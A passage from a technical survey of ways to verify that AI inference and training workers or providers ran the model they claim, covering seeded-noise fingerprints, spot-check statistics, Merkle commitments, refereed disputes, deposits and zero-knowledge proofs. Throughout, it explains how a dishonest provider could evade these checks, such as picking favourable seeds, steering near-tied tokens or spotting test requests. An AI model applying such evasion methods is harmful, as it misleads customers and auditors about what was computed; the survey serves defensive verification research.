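To stop workers from choosing easy problems, INTELLECT-2 assigns problems using a seed, which is the worker's address multiplied by the training step number, plus the number of files the worker has already submitted for that step. The verifier repeats the calculation. Since all the inputs are predictable, a worker could in principle work out the assignments for many addresses and register the most convenient one.

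The formula determines which problems a worker gets, but not the noise used to sample the answers. A worker could answer an assigned problem ten times and upload the attempt with the highest reward, and none of the checks Jaghouar and colleagues describe would detect it. That may not matter much for training, but it would if the answers were meant to show how well the model performs.

### Combining fingerprints with a known seed

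Karvonen and colleagues recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR when a verifier needs the highest confidence. Activation-DiFR's fingerprint quickly detects small changes to the computation, and Token-DiFR uses the seeded noise to check that each token came from the sampler. A provider could get a hand-written sentence past both checks only if every token had the highest score, or close to it, after the addition of noise the provider didn't choose.

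Prime Intellect similarly acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2*, its June 2025 announcement of a project to generate training data, that the original TOPLOC couldn't detect changes in sampling or "inputting arbitrary token sequences". TOPLOC v2 therefore adds reproducible Gumbel noise, so the verifier can repeat the sampling for all positions in parallel, with a margin of error.

The project also split large models across several workers, each holding only some of the layers. If the final output passes, TOPLOC v2 accepts the work of the whole group. If it fails, the verifier replays the computation one stage at a time until it finds the first faulty worker, and only that worker loses its reward.

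Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes the three-day run, in which 1,253 GPUs produced 4 million samples. Checking a sample typically took a twenty-fifth as much work as generating it again. Prime Intellect reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in 4 million samples. This shows that TOPLOC v2 rarely penalizes honest workers, but the release doesn't report what share of dishonest workers it would catch.

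The verifier's tolerance lets a provider choose between nearly tied tokens, and adding a fingerprint doesn't reduce that freedom. The provider can report the token it prefers, continue from it with the genuine model, and record a genuine fingerprint. By the earlier estimate, if the verifier accepted gaps of 0.1, a provider running Llama 3.1 8B could choose among about 140,000 acceptable versions of a 500-token answer, all with valid fingerprints. To narrow the choice, the verifier needs to know the provider's logits more exactly, for example from the complete hidden state behind each token, as in Song's system. For Llama 3.1 8B, that state takes up 8 kilobytes per token, compared with 8 bytes for a TOPLOC record.

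### Doing without the fingerprint

Fanucci and El Hassani dropped the fingerprint from training. Their network, Reliquary, also pays strangers to generate answers for reinforcement learning. A coordinator fixes the Gumbel noise for every position, and the trainer checks which token its own model would have picked. Since the trainer has to run the model over each answer anyway, the check adds almost no computation. Where the worker's token differs, the trainer trains on its own model's token instead, and the worker isn't paid for that token.

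In a run that ended in November 2026, 161 worker accounts supplied 15.75 billion tokens to train a 9-billion-parameter model. At positions where the model was less than 99% sure of the next token, 97.9% of the workers' tokens matched. In laboratory tests, the match rate also gave a fair indication of a worker's precision:

| Worker's set-up | Match rate |
|---|---|
| BF16, with logits computed in FP32 | 99.4% |
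| BF16 throughout | 98.6% |
| FP8 cache | 98.5% |
| FP8 weights | 96.3 to 97.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 85.5% |

FP8 weights were easy to recognise from a single answer, with an AUC of at least 0.98, but an FP8 cache was hard to recognise, with an AUC of 0.55. An activation fingerprint would help most with detecting the cache. Fanucci and El Hassani accept missing an FP8 cache because their trainer corrects the affected tokens.

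The experiments also suggest that a verifier can set a strict limit for each token. Reliquary samples at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k. On one 9-billion-parameter model with FP32 logits, no token from an honest worker with an RTX 4090 scored more than 0.191 below the winner. But some honest scores were infinite in Karvonen and colleagues' runs with top-p and top-k, which supports the suspicion that these filters cause most of the extreme cases. A limit of 0.2 would still let a provider choose between near ties, but it would almost always stop the provider from inserting an unlikely word, which Token-DiFR's capped average can miss.

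Reliquary's limits are far looser, because workers may use lower precision or a version of the model that is up to 16 training steps old. The trainer accepts an answer if at least 90% of the uncertain tokens match and no token falls more than 8 short. By the earlier bound, a limit of 8 can make a token nearly 3,000 times as likely to be acceptable as it was to be sampled. Fanucci and El Hassani say they can't guarantee that they will detect a forger who stays within these limits. The noise for a whole answer is also fixed in advance, so a worker could steer the text towards a point where later noise favours a particular word.

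Reliquary was stricter with the final benchmark results. The network's workers generated those answers too, and Reliquary refused any answer that didn't follow the assigned noise instead of correcting it. Missing and truncated answers counted as failures, so nobody could raise the score by dropping bad runs. During training, Reliquary also used TOPLOC for evaluations of the model's first 140 versions.

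These rules protect Reliquary from its workers, but the public still has to trust Reliquary to choose the noise fairly. Its coordinator picks the secret number that generates the noise and commits to it when it adopts each version of the model, but it could try several numbers first. A public randomness beacon would remove the need for that trust.

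## How many outputs to check, and how to choose them

Reliquary can check every answer because its trainer has to run the model over all of them anyway. For most services, each check takes extra compute, so a verifier replays only a random subset of the outputs.

Suppose a fraction p of the provider's records are false, meaning that the output did not come from the stated specification. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k of them are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

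1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya considers a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of drawing at least one false record, and about 4,600 checks raise this to 99%. If a fraction p of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance.

The total number of records isn't in the formula, which assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, gives the exact version for drawing without repeats. If m of N records are false, the chance is

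1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 0.1% false records and 3,200 checks, this gives 97.9% for a log of 10,000 records and 96% for a log of a million or a billion. A huge service therefore needs no more checks than a medium-sized one. However, a verifier who wants a separate verdict on each of ten models needs a full sample for each model.

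### Imperfect tests and false alarms

If the test catches a false record only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ. With d = 0.5, the 3,200 checks have an 80% chance of catching at least one, instead of 96%.

A weak test can still be enough against a provider that cheats often. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that catches only 1% of false responses and never flags an honest one. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching it, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A perfect test would need the same number of checks against a provider that cheats on one request in 1,000.

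False alarms are harder to make up for. At a false positive rate of 1%, 3,200 honest records produce about 32 alarms. If 0.1% of the records are false and the test catches all of them, they add only about three more, so about ten out of eleven flagged records are honest. Counting the alarms doesn't help much, because an honest provider's total could easily fall between 21 and 43. To catch a provider with 0.1% false records 95% of the time, while accusing an honest one only 1% of the time, the verifier would need about 166,000 checks, compared with about 3,000 if the test had no false alarms.

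Guo and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold for each response, with an estimated false positive rate below one in 100,000. They propose auditing 3,000 responses a day and rejecting the provider if more than three fail. An honest provider would be rejected on fewer than one day in 10 million. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, the provider would be rejected on at least 30% of days, and its chance of passing every day for a month would be below one in 40,000. In their experiments, the test caught 1.3 to 10.3% of responses from FP8 models and 42 to 99% of those from a smaller substitute model.

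The false positive rate is the weak point because Guo and colleagues extrapolated it from the highest scores among honest responses. They had only a few thousand responses, too few to observe such rare errors. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an honest provider would fail on about 35% of days.

### Why more reruns don't fix a loose threshold

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how a loose threshold can bring d close to zero. The experiment used a small pipeline that answers questions from the HotpotQA dataset with Claude Sonnet 5. The provider publishes hashes of each step's input and output. A challenger later reruns the step several times, without a shared seed, and measures the distance in meaning between each new output and the original. The challenger accepts the original if the median distance is at most 0.608.

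Alimoğlu chose this threshold on 15 questions and tested it on 15 others. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. It did much worse against false answers to the right question. The table shows how many answers the challenger rejected after five reruns, with the fixed threshold and with a threshold calculated from the reruns themselves:

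| Original answer | Fixed threshold | Threshold from the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Copied from another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer tailored to the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer tailored to the new threshold | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Honest reruns were typically a distance of 0.088 from the original and ordinary false answers 0.240, so a fixed threshold of 0.608 accepts both. One false answer, which reversed the order of two Civil War battles, had a distance of only 0.115. Extra reruns measure such a distance more precisely but don't make it larger. The threshold caught 3 of the 29 false answers with one rerun and 2 with five.

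The new threshold is the average distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation, so it is tight when the model answers consistently. Part of the improvement comes simply from the new threshold being stricter. The best fixed threshold that still accepted all 15 honest answers caught 9 of the 29 false ones. With only three reruns, the new threshold also rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Alimoğlu calculated these results from stored data and has not yet built the new threshold into the protocol.

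The sample size in this experiment is the number of reruns of one output, while k in the spot-check formula is the number of different outputs. Checking more outputs can make up for a low d, but the number needed can be large. If a test catches 2 in 29 false records, it takes about 46,000 checks to have a 96% chance of exposing a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its records. If the test also rejects 1 in 45 honest records, those checks will produce about 1,000 false alarms.

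No sample is large enough if d is zero, which happens when a provider replaces a few words but stays within the limit on Token-DiFR's average score. Replaying with a known seed allows a much tighter limit, because honest results then hardly vary.

### Faults in every output and faults in one

When a fault affects every output, the verifier can combine weak evidence from many of them. Karvonen and colleagues typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an FP8 cache with Token-DiFR, or 2 to 10 answers of 500 tokens each.

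Combining evidence works less well if the provider degrades only some of its answers. If one answer in ten is degraded, the average score shifts by a tenth as much while the noise stays about the same, so the verifier needs roughly 100 times as many tokens. Guo and colleagues judge each response separately for this reason.

A spot check will probably miss a single altered output. If one record in a log of a million is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.32% chance of finding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which deals with tampering in compressed model files, proves that the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total number of items divided by the number altered. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false record, the verifier has to check 95% of the log.

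A verifier needs to individually check any output that is important by itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a framework for auditing fine-tuning and inference that lets clients concentrate their checks on the parts that worry them most. Similarly, a verifier could replay every published benchmark answer and a random sample of the other outputs.

False records may also come in clusters. Cankaya's 3,200 checks consist of 50 batches of 64 requests each, and *Seal, Then Sample* warns against counting requests that share one random draw as separate audits. If the provider falsifies 0.1% of batches in their entirety, checking 50 batches has only a 5% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 96% would take 3,200 batches, or 64 times as much computation.

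### Fixing the log before the draw

The formula holds only if the provider can't adjust its records to the verifier's choice. So the provider has to fix every record before the verifier chooses which ones to check, and must be unable to predict that choice.

A provider can commit to a whole log by storing the records in a Merkle tree and publishing the tree's final hash, called the root, along with the number of records. Suppose the log has eight records and the verifier later asks for record 3. The provider sends that record with three hashes: that of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. An altered record would lead to a different root.

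Doubling the log adds only one hash to each proof. In a log of a million records, each proof has 20 hashes and takes up 640 bytes, so the proofs for 3,200 records take up about 2 megabytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure inside a single computation. The provider fixes all the intermediate values with one root, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input.

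A Merkle tree shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when it was made. The verifier still has to replay the record to check it, and can't rule out missing runs without knowing that the log is complete.

The log's root shouldn't determine the sample by itself. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, 3,200 checks miss all of them about 4% of the time. The provider could therefore keep making small changes to the log and recomputing the root until the sample contained no false records, which would take about 25 tries on average. *Seal, Then Sample* measured 12.5 milliseconds per try in a similar attack on records of GPT-2's computations.

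Song offers a mode that compensates for such a search by using a larger sample. If half of a computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss the bad part with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ tries succeed with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. By the same standard, detecting 0.1% false records would take about 72,000 checks. Using randomness from an outside source requires far fewer checks.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a sampling protocol for private data, such as secret benchmark questions, that would also suit a log of AI outputs. The owner of the data hashes each item together with a secret random number, so that nobody can work out the content by guessing. The owner then sends the list of hashes to several independent servers, which sign receipts. A public beacon publishes a new random number every three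 seconds, and the number published two rounds after the owner signs the list determines the sample. The draw is fair if the beacon is sound and at least one of the required servers is honest. If the owner can't produce a selected item, the audit fails.

The owner might still register the same data several times and show only the luckiest draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor sees 10% of the items. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but an owner with five draws has at least one that misses them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the servers accept only one registration under a name agreed in advance. The auditor also asks the servers directly what they registered, so the owner can't abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical failure.

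For small logs, it is better to draw a fixed number of records at random than to select each record independently. If 50 of 100 records are false, drawing one record finds a false one half the time. Selecting each record with a 1% chance finds at least one false record only 39.5% of the time, because 37% of the time it selects no records.

### Sending test requests

Guo and colleagues' auditor sends its own requests instead of drawing from a log. The provider must then be unable to tell test requests from ordinary ones, or it could answer only the tests honestly. The auditor therefore imitates an ordinary user and asks for evidence only after receiving the response. If the provider recognised nine out of ten tests, only 320 of 3,200 would remain useful, and the chance of catching a false response when 0.1% of responses are false would fall from 96% to 27%. Drawing from a log of real requests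 avoids this problem because the provider has already answered them.

### What the checks cost

Checking an output with prefill takes less computing time than generating it. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill's throughput at 3 to 10 times that of generation, and Karvonen and colleagues put it at 3 to 5 times. A verifier who wants bit-for-bit identical results from ordinary kernels doesn't get this saving.

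Cankaya estimates the computation at two operations per parameter per token. For 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. One H100 would take about two hours at the peak speed *LLM-42* measured for cuBLAS. Processing all 19.2 million tokens would cost less than $60, even at the generation price of three dollars per million tokens used earlier.

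Emulating the GPU on ordinary processors takes far more computing power. Cankaya calculates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, or about 30 if emulation takes ten times as long. With 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the figure rises to about 2,750 processors, which is probably too low because it leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. At the speed of Badash and colleagues' unoptimised simulator, even the smaller job would need 16,000 computers running for a day.

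### Checking parts of an answer

A verifier can also replay only part of an answer. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) divide an answer into segments and have several validators each check a few random ones. To check a segment, a validator gives the model the prompt and all the earlier text, regenerates the segment and compares the tokens. The validator also needs the sampling noise for those positions.

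On one GPU, Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to generate a 792-token answer. Regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth as long, and regenerating the last 400 took 19.85 seconds.

If f of n segments are false and each of q validators checks r segments, the chance that at least one validator finds a false segment is

1 − [C(n − f, r) / C(n, r)]^q.

Chong and colleagues simulated an answer with 20 segments, two of them false. When five validators each checked one segment, they found a false one about 40% of the time. Ten validators found one 65% of the time, and 88% of the time when each checked two segments.

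The scheme reduces the work for each validator but not necessarily the total. Ten validators checking two segments each regenerate 20 segments, as many as the whole answer contains. If they divided the segments among themselves instead of choosing at random, they would find every false segment with the same total work. A single prefill pass would also cover every token, and at three to five times the speed of generation it would take 6 to 11 seconds. Replaying segments makes most sense when a verifier needs an exact match and prefill rounds differently from generation. Replaying also requires matching hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on an RTX 4000 Ada and checked it on an A40, the check failed.

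### Who has the weights and the prompts

Anyone who replays an output needs the model's weights, so the public can check open-weight models but not closed ones. Song points out that a customer of a closed service also lacks the seed and the full text the model received, which may include a hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning.

The developer of a closed model can check its own service. Rinberg and colleagues propose a verification server isolated from the machines that serve customers. It can catch software faults and an attacker who controls one of those machines, but customers still have to trust the developer's report. To convince outsiders, the developer could give an independent auditor access to the weights. It should publish a hash of the weights beforehand, so the auditor can confirm they are the ones the developer claims to run.

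Replaying real requests also exposes customers' conversations to the auditor. A sample of 3,200 from a million requests reveals 0.32% of them, and a larger sample gives more assurance but less privacy. Replaying whole batches reveals even more. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that open-weight models' computations are correct, has a similar problem because its verifier needs every prompt and output in a batch. It therefore limits each batch to one client's requests unless the auditor is entitled to see every request in the batch.

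Customers could instead check their own requests, but each would have only a small sample, so they would have to pool their results to judge the whole service. An auditor who sends test requests doesn't need to read anyone's conversations, but will miss a provider that cheats only certain customers.

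## Settling a failed check with referees or cryptographic proofs

When a replay fails, the verifier concludes that the provider departed from the specification. The provider may reply that the verifier used the wrong software or is lying. Outsiders have no reason to believe one over the other. A third party could rerun the whole answer, as in EigenAI, but it would need the full model and a suitable GPU. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2011, lets a referee with much less computing power decide who is right.

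### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose the computation of an answer has 1,024 steps. The provider and the verifier start from the same specification but end with different results. Each hashes its intermediate values after every step and gives the referee a commitment to the list of hashes, so neither can change its hashes during the dispute.

The referee then looks for a step where both sides started with the same values but finished with different ones. It first compares their hashes after step 512. If the hashes match, it searches the second half of the steps, and otherwise the first. If the two sides diverged at step 700, the referee compares the hashes after steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, and is left with step 700. Each comparison halves the range, so ten are always enough for 1,024 steps, and 20 for a million.

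One of the parties then sends the referee the inputs to the disputed step. The referee checks them against the hash both parties agreed on, then recomputes only that step to see which of the two reported results, if either, is right.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, adapts this method to neural networks. It first finds the training or inference step where the two sides diverged, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Each round has fewer than 100 hashes, so both parties send them all at once instead of using binary search. With 32 hashes per round, searching 1,024 steps would take two rounds.

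For each operation, the parties record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee can settle many disputes from these records without computing anything. If the parties name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, it traces that input back to the committed weights or to an earlier operation whose output both accepted. It recomputes the operation only if they agree on everything but the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Drawing a token is also an operation, so if the seed is one of the agreed inputs, the referee can decide whether a token followed from it.

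If one party is honest, the referee accepts that party's output. If both are lying, it exposes one of them and accepts the other's false output. If the provider secretly controls the verifier, the verifier won't raise a dispute.

Verde needs bit-exact results because it compares hashes, which don't show how far apart two values are. With ordinary kernels on different GPUs, two honest parties' results would diverge at the first operation that rounded differently. The referee's GPU might match one party's result by chance, and the referee would then wrongly rule against the other.

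Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, threads can compute the entries of the result in any order, but a single thread adds up the products for each entry, one after another. RepOps works in FP32 because most GPUs follow the same rounding standard for that format. On A100s, it took 58% longer than standard FP32 software for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. Most services use BF16, which is about twice as fast as FP32, so the larger model would take roughly four times as long with RepOps as in normal service. RepOps supports only models that fit on one GPU.

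If the provider and verifier use the same type of GPU, the batch-invariant kernels described earlier would be a faster choice. The referee might not need that GPU, because it could emulate the disputed operation on a CPU. Emulation is far too slow for a whole model but acceptable for a single operation.

### Disputes between machines that round differently

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets the two sides use different GPUs and ordinary FP32 kernels. It sets a limit on the error of each operation instead of requiring equal hashes. The provider posts a commitment to its result, and the result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set time. A challenger who reruns the model and finds too large a difference can open a dispute, which freezes the provider's deposit.

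The provider divides the computation into several parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger picks the first part whose output is outside the limits, which means accepting everything before it. They repeat this on the chosen part until one operation is left. With four parts per round, 1,024 operations take five rounds. Whoever misses a deadline loses the round.

Because both sides have now accepted the same inputs, the referee only has to allow for one operation's rounding error, not the error accumulated over the whole model. Yao and colleagues calculate this allowance in two ways.

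**Worst-case bounds** on rounding error follow from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Anyone can check a result against them with little compute, and an honestly computed result always passes, but the bounds are very loose. For a sum of n products in FP32, a standard bound is n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 4,096 products with an average absolute value of 1, the bound is 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 = 1. If the products have random signs, most of the rounding errors cancel, and the actual error is typically around 0.0001.

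**Measured thresholds** come from running each operation on several types of GPU and recording how much the results differ. For language models and similar networks, they were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. Because these thresholds are statistical, Yao and colleagues have a small committee recompute the operation and vote, which works only if most of its members are honest.

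Yao and colleagues tested the limits on four models, including Qwen3-8B, by searching for small changes to the intermediate values that would alter the model's result without exceeding any limit. Up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone, but none succeeded against the measured thresholds, which also failed no honest runs. The system added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time.

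These results don't carry over directly to BF16 services. The worst-case bounds assume that the hardware rounds each result to the nearest representable number, but NVIDIA's tensor cores cut off the extra digits. A provider could still choose between two tokens that are almost tied.

### How large a deposit has to be

A verdict deters cheating only if losing is expensive. Suppose a false answer gains the provider g, the verifier checks an answer with probability c, and a check of a false answer leads to a conviction with probability d. If a convicted provider loses a deposit D, cheating doesn't pay when

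c × d × D > g.

At three dollars per million tokens, a 500-token answer sells for $0.0015. Suppose the provider saves $0.001 per answer by using a smaller model, the verifier checks 1% of answers, and half of the checks on false answers end in conviction. The expected penalty for a false answer is 0.005 × D, where D is the deposit, so the deposit must be more than $0.20 per answer to make cheating unprofitable.

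If the same deposit backs many answers, it has to cover everything the provider can gain before the first verdict. A provider that serves a million false answers in that time saves $1,000, so a deposit below $1,000 wouldn't deter it even if conviction were certain.

A large deposit makes false convictions expensive for honest providers. If 1% of answers are checked and one check in 1,000 wrongly costs an honest provider $1,000, its expected loss is $0.01 per answer (0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000), more than six times the price of the answer. To keep the loss below 1% of the price, no more than about 1.5 checks in a million can end in a false conviction. Few statistical tests are that reliable, so a failed test should open a dispute rather than trigger the penalty directly.

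The condition also assumes that somebody honest keeps checking. Replaying an answer with prefill costs roughly $0.0004. If a verifier earns only the $0.20 deposit of each provider it convicts, checking is profitable only when more than 0.4% of answers are false. Once deterrence works, verifiers lose money and stop, and cheating becomes profitable again. Someone therefore has to pay verifiers for each check, whether or not it finds a false answer. Challengers should also put down a deposit, or they could harass honest providers for free.

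Deposits work less well when a single answer is valuable. If a doctored benchmark answer is worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit must be $200 million at the same chances of checking and conviction. Checking every benchmark answer would reduce this to $2 million. If the provider can choose the seed, no deposit deters it from searching for one that produces the answer it wants, because the published answer replays correctly and the chance of conviction is zero.

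### Proofs that need no referee

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can convince anyone that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. The verifier doesn't rerun the model, and no second party has to be honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to detect when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model or when an attacker tampers with the tokens.

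Random tests make a cryptographic proof much quicker to check than redoing the computation. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A and B. Computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers r and compare C·r with A·(B·r), which takes about 50 million. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Modern proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the verifier needs only a commitment to the matrices.

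Operations such as softmax have no comparable shortcut. The prover usually looks up their results in a table and proves that every lookup was correct. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* counts 108 billion lookups.

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which it had to do only once, and 803 seconds for each proof. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues still put the cost of a proof at 10,000 times that of the computation or more. Newer systems are far faster:

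| System | Model | Tokens | Time on one GPU | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |

For the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, the last column counts only the parameters that each token uses. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from better GPUs. On CPUs, proofs are still slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Small with 16 tokens takes 104 seconds on 32 CPU threads.

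### Why providers don't prove every token

Cost is the most obvious reason not to prove every output. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents in GPU time, while the inference costs about 0.13 cents on the same GPU. The proof takes 50 times as long as inference on Sable's own engine and about 90 times as long as on a standard FP8 engine. Song reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's system, takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, and Pogorelec (2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. To prove everything it served, a provider would need dozens of times as many GPUs.

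Sable and FlashProve also prove an integer version of the model, because their proofs work with whole numbers, not floating-point rounding. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the BF16 model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. A provider that serves the BF16 model therefore can't honestly prove many of its answers. It would have to serve the integer version instead. Sable's integer version generates text at 79% of the speed of FP8 when handling 32 requests together. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models lost little quality, scoring within 1.7 points of BF16 on a maths test and a general knowledge test.

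In return, the check on an integer model is exact, with no tolerance for numerical error. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the point where the answer stops, and the draw of each token from a seed that depends on a random number from the customer. The provider can't choose between near ties, because only one token is correct at each position. Sable uses inverse transform sampling, which would be a poor choice if the verifier had to accept small errors but does no harm when the numbers are exact.

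FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof checks only whether one token was the most likely continuation of a text, not whether tokens were randomly sampled as claimed. Sable checks sampling but doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is also 135 megabytes, so Sable suits auditors of open-weight models better than ordinary customers.

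Song's system is designed to hide the weights and check sampling while the provider serves its usual floating-point model. It tests randomly chosen parts of the computation and allows some rounding error in each operation, much as Yao and colleagues do. In calibration tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix and expert computations failed. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, making a proof took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as inference. Song suggests proving about 1% of responses.

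Song's default settings can't establish that an answer is unaltered. They guarantee detection only if at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. Lowering this threshold to a tenth would make proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation. Song designed the system to catch providers that save computation, and changing a few words doesn't save any.

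Anchuri and colleagues save most of the computing time by giving up cryptographic certainty. Their provider commits to the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens a few random paths through them. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, Anchuri and colleagues have to assume that a different computation would look different along the opened paths, and opening a path reveals the weights on it.

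### Proving a few random requests

As with replays, a verifier can check only a random sample of requests. With Sable, 3,200 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $205, compared with less than $60 for the replays in the earlier example.

Guo and colleagues built IMMACULATE, the audit system described earlier, around such a sample. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model.
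2. While it answers a request with its ordinary software, it saves the logits at every discrete choice, such as picking a token or an expert. It returns a commitment to them with the answer.
3. After receiving the answer, the auditor asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices, and proves how far the saved logits lie from the full-precision ones.

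Forcing the same choices in both runs keeps a single flipped token from making them diverge. The provider has to save at most about a kilobyte per token, and it can delete the data if nobody asks for a proof within a set time.

IMMACULATE converts both sets of logits to probabilities and measures their total variation distance. In the three-token example, lowering the second logit from 1.90 to 1.88 gives a distance of 0.005. Guo and colleagues ran four models on 1,500 maths and trivia questions and counted how often the distance exceeded 0.1:

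| Claimed model | Honest BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

The test flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. Saving the logits and committing to them reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. Guo and colleagues expect to audit fewer than one request in 100,000, so the audits would add less than 1% to the total time.

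Guo and colleagues ran the full-precision model inside TDX, a feature of Intel processors that isolates a program from the machine's owner and certifies which program ran. An auditor who accepts the result therefore has to trust Intel. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement, but Guo and colleagues did not use one in these experiments or measure its overhead.

IMMACULATE also does little to prevent selection. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests to save or earn money, and they exclude attacks that take extra computation, such as a search over seeds. The provider could add the outside seed to its proof, since the logits and the noise together determine each token. But it could still commit to logits slightly altered to favour a particular token. In the three-token example, it could raise the second logit by 0.4 before the distance reached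 0.1, which would change the sampled token in about one draw in ten.

### What each side reveals and whom it trusts

| Method | The provider reveals | The verifier reveals | Who or what has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Weights, prompt, seed and settings, to the verifier | Its verdict | The verifier |
| Refereed replay | The same, plus hashes and the inputs of one operation to the referee | Hashes of its own intermediate values | The referee and at least one of the two parties |
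| Refereed replay with tolerance | The same | The same | Also most of the committee, if it has to vote |
| Proofs of sampled requests | Commitments, and proofs for the sampled requests | Which requests were tests, after the answers arrive | The proof system or the maker of the secure processor |

A referee protects an honest provider from a false accusation, but it doesn't make closed models easier to check. The verifier still needs the weights to produce a competing result, and the referee may see some of the weights when it recomputes the disputed operation. A developer that won't show its weights to anyone can only offer cryptographic proofs that hide them.

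Hidden weights create a different problem, because a proof shows only that the answer came from the weights the provider committed to. Anyone can recompute an open model's commitment from the published files, but the provider of a closed model could commit to a worse model from the start. Song cites Gong, Liu and Li's Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider fills a large model with zeros or simple patterns, so that it has the advertised size but takes little computation to run, and its proofs would still be valid. To rule this out, someone the public trusts has to test the committed model or inspect its weights.
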